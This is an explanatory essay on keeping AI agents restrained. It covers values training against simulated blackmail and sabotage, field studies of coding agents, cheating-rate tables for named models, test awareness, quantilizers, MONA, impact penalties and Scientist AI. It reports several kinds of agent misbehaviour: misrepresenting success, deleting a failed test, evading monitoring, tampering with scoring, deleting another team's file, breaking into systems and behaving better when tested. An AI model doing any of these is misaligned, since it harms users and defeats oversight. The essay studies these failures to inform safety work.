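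Developers can try to lower p by training a model to have good values, by limiting how hard a system optimises, or by designing a system that doesn't pursue goals at all. Only the first approach is widely used, so most of the evidence from real agents concerns it.

### Training with reasons

Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Under the constitution, the models are meant to be honest and helpful, avoid harmful actions, and not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. A model that had absorbed these principles should also behave well in situations that no rule covers.

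*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to achieve this after finding the simulated blackmail described earlier in its own and other companies' models. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They measured how often a model misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

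The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and leaving final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the new set it also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice. Training on the new set lowered the rate to about 3%.

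The most efficient training data looked much less like the test. In these examples, the user rather than Claude faced a dilemma, such as whether to evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude gave advice. Claude drafted each answer and rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution.

| Added training data | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
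| The same, with ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with reasons and about three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users, with 1/28 as much data as the previous row | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the rewriting step | 19% |

Both datasets reached 1%, but the model trained to give advice had the best overall score on a broader automated audit, while training on similar dilemmas hadn't reduced misbehaviour outside those dilemmas. Anthropic had already released a model with that weakness, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on artificial dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a difference the blackmail test alone would not have revealed.

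Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, none of them aimed at the test scenarios. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

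### How far trained values carry over

Seven months later, in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found, since some of their training carried over to new situations but their first attempt didn't.

OpenAI has had less success with a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the final stages of its training. The bad documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests of chat and agents, the choice of documents made no substantial difference.

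Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results. But that later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it probably reinforced what the documents had taught. OpenAI also used different models and documents, so it is hard to say why it got a different result. One plausible explanation is that trained values fade unless later training supports them. That would be a serious problem for agents, because developers increasingly reward them for finishing tasks.

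Evidence from real use is mixed too. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% included a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% included a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported "Integration Tests Converted". If the company with 50 agents ran 400 sessions a day, it could expect about eight severe cases of each kind every day.

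Anthropic's models have also broken into real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three such incidents, along with the unauthorised actions in AISI's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards, but they did have the training that was supposed to make them careful, and it didn't stop them.

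### How often agents cheat

The methods in *Teaching Claude Why* aren't meant to stop reward hacking, and Kutasov and colleagues say the methods wouldn't stop it if a model's training encouraged it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

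The table combines results from Gray Swan's site with figures from Faisal and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
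| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. All these models can do useful work as agents, so a company can lower p a great deal by choosing a different one. Small differences between models are less reliable because the margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

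A low cheating rate doesn't show that a model is careful in other ways. Faisal reports that Google's newest models cheated more often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but were among the best at resisting prompt injection. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

Results also depend heavily on the tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in the cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 12.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1% of the time. When asked afterwards, most of the models did not admit to doing anything wrong.

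### When a model recognises the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect behaviour in Anthropic's tests, described earlier, depended partly on recognising that they were tests. Such awareness weakens the evidence from any test, because a low score could mean that the model rarely misbehaves or that it usually recognises tests. Suppose a model cheats in 4% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured cheating rate will be 0.8%. A model that cheats in 40% of real tasks but recognises 98% of tests would get the same score.

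A model can behave more carefully during a test without intending to deceive anyone, just as a learner driver may check every mirror during a driving test because they are nervous. The examiner still learns little about behavior outside the test.

Training can make the problem worse. If developers train a model on their own tests until it stops misbehaving, they may teach it to behave well only in situations that resemble those tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but a model may still detect signs that an unfamiliar situation is artificial.

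Developers can rely less on such tests by also studying real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployments, and audits in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Real sessions, like those Zhang studied, are probably the hardest for a model to mistake for a test. But somebody has to recognise the misbehaviour in the record, and 8,600 sessions are too few to find something that happens once in a million.

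### Quantilizers

Another way to build in restraint is to assume that a system's goal will be slightly wrong and limit how hard the system pursues it. If a shop tells an agent to maximise its review scores, the plan with the highest expected score may be to write fake reviews. A plan that is expected to score well, but short of the maximum, is more likely to be one a sensible manager would choose.

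In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a precise version of this idea called a quantilizer. It uses a score for each action, a fraction q, and a trusted distribution. The trusted distribution is a random way of choosing actions that is already known to be fairly safe, such as doing what a randomly chosen careful employee would do. The quantilizer ranks actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities in that distribution.

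Suppose careful employees would come up with 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which would be a disaster. With q at 1%, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten highest-scoring plans. If the disastrous plan is among those ten, the quantilizer has a 10% chance of picking it. A system that always picked the highest-scoring plan would be certain to pick the disastrous one if it scored highest.

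The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let T(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be its cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the total probability, so it has to scale up the probabilities of the remaining actions by 1/q to make them add up to 1. Every other action gets a probability of zero. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a, then for every action

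Q(a) ≤ T(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ T(a)c(a).

The last sum is the trusted distribution's expected cost. If this cost is at most C, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most C/q. With C = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the bound is 0.1, which matches the 10% chance in the example.

The main attraction of the method is that the bound holds even if no one knows which actions are costly. Raising q to 0.1 lowers the bound to 0.01, but the quantilizer then behaves more like an ordinary employee. Lowering q to 0.001 raises the bound to 1, which would allow a disaster that is certain to happen.

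Some developers do something similar when they generate several answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score. Choosing from n answers makes any given answer at most n times as likely as it would be if the model generated only one. The expected harm is therefore at most nC, where C is the expected harm from a single generated answer. Choosing the best of 100 answers has the same bound as a quantilizer with q at 1%.

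### Why quantilizers are hard to use

The bound applies to one choice, but agents make many. If each of 20,000 daily actions caused an expected 0.1 disasters, the company could have 2,000 disasters a day. To keep the expected number below one a year with q at 1%, the trusted distribution would need a rate below about one disaster per 730 million actions.

A quantilizer limits harm less well when the harm comes from a combination of actions. If a quantilizer with q at 1% chooses each step separately, a harmful pair of steps can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Designers can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose among whole plans, but then they need a trusted distribution over those plans.

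Such a distribution has no obvious source. A language model that imitates people also imitates their mistakes, and it may imitate people badly in rare situations, where accuracy matters most. Even to be 95% confident that C is below 0.001, a company would have to observe about 3,000 typical choices without a disaster.

The method also works poorly for tasks at which people rarely succeed. If human chemists would propose a successful drug only once in a million attempts, q would have to be around one in a million for the quantilizer to find one reliably. The bound would then be about a million times C, which is useless unless the chemists' proposals were almost never dangerous.

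Designers can also limit how far ahead a system optimises. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Google DeepMind's MONA, by Sebastian Farquhar, David Lindner and Rohin Shah, as an example. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for whatever it leads to later, so a system can learn a trick that earns a reward only after several steps. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer thinks the step is.

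In one of MONA's experiments, a simulated robot earned points for every box it pushed into a hole, although its designers wanted only one box there. A camera was supposed to stop the robot after the first box. With ordinary training, the robot learned to block the camera with one box and push in the rest. With MONA, it didn't learn this trick, because blocking the camera earned nothing immediately and the overseer saw no merit in it. The overseer works during training, so nobody has to approve the finished system's actions. But the system can't learn a good long-term strategy that the overseer doesn't appreciate, and MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step.

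### Penalties on side effects

A system can also lose points for changing the world more than its task requires. With such an impact penalty, it maximises

task score − λ × impact,

where λ sets how much side effects matter. Suppose a cleaning robot scores 12 for a fast route that breaks a vase and 10 for a slower route that doesn't, and the broken vase counts as 5 units of impact. If λ is 1, the fast route is worth only 7, so the robot takes the slow one. If λ is 0.2, the fast route is worth 11 and the robot breaks the vase. If λ is very high, the robot may not clean at all, because every movement changes something.

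Choosing λ is easier than defining impact, which needs a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is the room as the robot found it, the robot loses points when somebody eats the food on the table, so it has a reason to stop them. A better baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but this can lead the robot to undo its own work. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so once the robot has its reward, it can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

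Designers can prevent this by having the robot compare each step with doing nothing from that moment on. The robot must then also predict the later effects of each step, or it will ignore delayed harm.

Designers also have to decide what counts as a large change. One measure counts the situations that an action makes unreachable. Another, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is based on how much the action changes the system's ability to achieve various other goals. Deleting the only copy of a database would count as a large change under both. But leaking a password leaves every file in place, so it would count only if the measure also tracked what people know.

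The penalty also depends on how accurately the system predicts the effects of its actions. If the PocketOS agent really expected its deletion to affect only staging, a penalty based on that guess would have been small, and the agent would have deleted the live database anyway. Most experiments with these penalties used small simulated worlds where the program could calculate every consequence, which isn't possible for a customer's reaction to an email.

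### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid building AI agents where possible. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world but doesn't act in it or try to please anyone. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by weighing those theories by how likely they are.

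Scientist AI is meant to be honest about uncertainty, which would make it useful for checking other AI systems. Suppose a coding agent wants to delete a storage volume. There is a 90% chance that the backups are somewhere else, which would make the deletion harmless, and a 10% chance that they are on the same volume and would be lost too. A system that acted on its best guess would allow the deletion. Scientist AI would report a 10% chance of disaster, and a program that blocks any action with a risk above one in 10,000 would stop it.

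Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in donations. It planned to begin with freely available models, show that the method worked, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a much larger version. Bengio said at the time that the checking system would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checked. A system that capable will be expensive. The *Shallow review* puts Google DeepMind's 2024 spending at £1.3 billion, excluding most of its computing costs.

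The main objection to Scientist AI is that people will turn it into an agent. A programmer could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, have software carry out that action, report the result and ask again. Even if every answer is honest, the loop as a whole would pursue the goal. The loop would take very little code, and companies have strong commercial reasons to write it, since they want software that fixes the web shop as well as software that predicts whether a fix will work.

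The objection doesn't affect Scientist AI's use as a check, because somebody else has already built the agent it checks. But Scientist AI is then an automated reviewer, and the company still has to show that its estimates are accurate. The objection is much stronger against the hope that non-agentic systems will make agents unnecessary.

A system that only answers questions can influence events. A widely trusted prediction that a bank will fail may cause the failure. If training rewards a system for predictions that come true, the system could learn to prefer those that bring themselves about. One remedy is to have it predict what would happen if nobody ever read its answer, although the answer may then be less useful to people who do read it.

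### Dropping review without proof of restraint

Developers can't safely test whether a model will behave well in situations where misbehaviour could succeed, because a failure would be the disaster they want to prevent. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls these situations "dangerous inputs". It proposes making sure that an AI follows instructions where going rogue isn't a real option, checking that it isn't faking its good behaviour there, and learning enough about how training generalises to predict what it will do on dangerous inputs. Lindsey's comment and OpenAI's negative results both suggest that researchers are still far from knowing enough to make that prediction.

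A company can drop review without certainty, however. In the earlier example, approval costs $2 and the reviewer catches half of all errors. If an agent gets through 3,000 realistic trials without a harmful choice, the company can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.1%. For a $50 refund, the expected loss is then at most 5 cents, so approval isn't worth $2. For a deletion that could cost $10,000, the expected loss could be as high as $10, and review would save $5 of that. The company should keep reviewing deletions until it can show that p is below 0.04%, which would take about 7,500 clean trials.

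Those figures assume that the agent behaves the same way in trials as it does at work. If it recognises 80% of the trials as tests and behaves better in them, only the other 1,500 are informative, and the 0.04% becomes 0.2%. The company would then have to keep reviewing deletions, but it could still safely leave refunds unreviewed. Restraint that nobody can verify is therefore a reasonable basis for dropping review when outer limits keep B small, but a poor one when a single mistake could be ruinous.

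How much safer a new model must be to replace human review also depends on how good the review was. If people catch only 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's study, removing the reviewers raises the number that go ahead by about 16%. A new model that made 14% fewer harmful choices would offset that increase. If people catch 60%, as in Yan's experiment, removing the reviewers multiplies the number by 2.5, and the new model would have to make 60% fewer harmful choices. Some of the differences between models in Gray Swan's results are larger than 60%.

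But an attacker can raise p by looking for whatever fools a particular model. If all 50 of a company's agents run on that model, the same trick may work on all of them at about the same time, so the company should count what the agents could do together when it decides whether B is small enough.

A good record with one model may also be weak evidence about the next. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes that most current models seem "pretty well aligned" but that he remains very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC*, an essay about the Alignment Research Center, gives one reason. Monitoring, control and better training incentives will probably all break down once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the methods may well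 fail at around the same time, in which case an unreliable model and an unreliable monitor would offer little protection against each other's mistakes.
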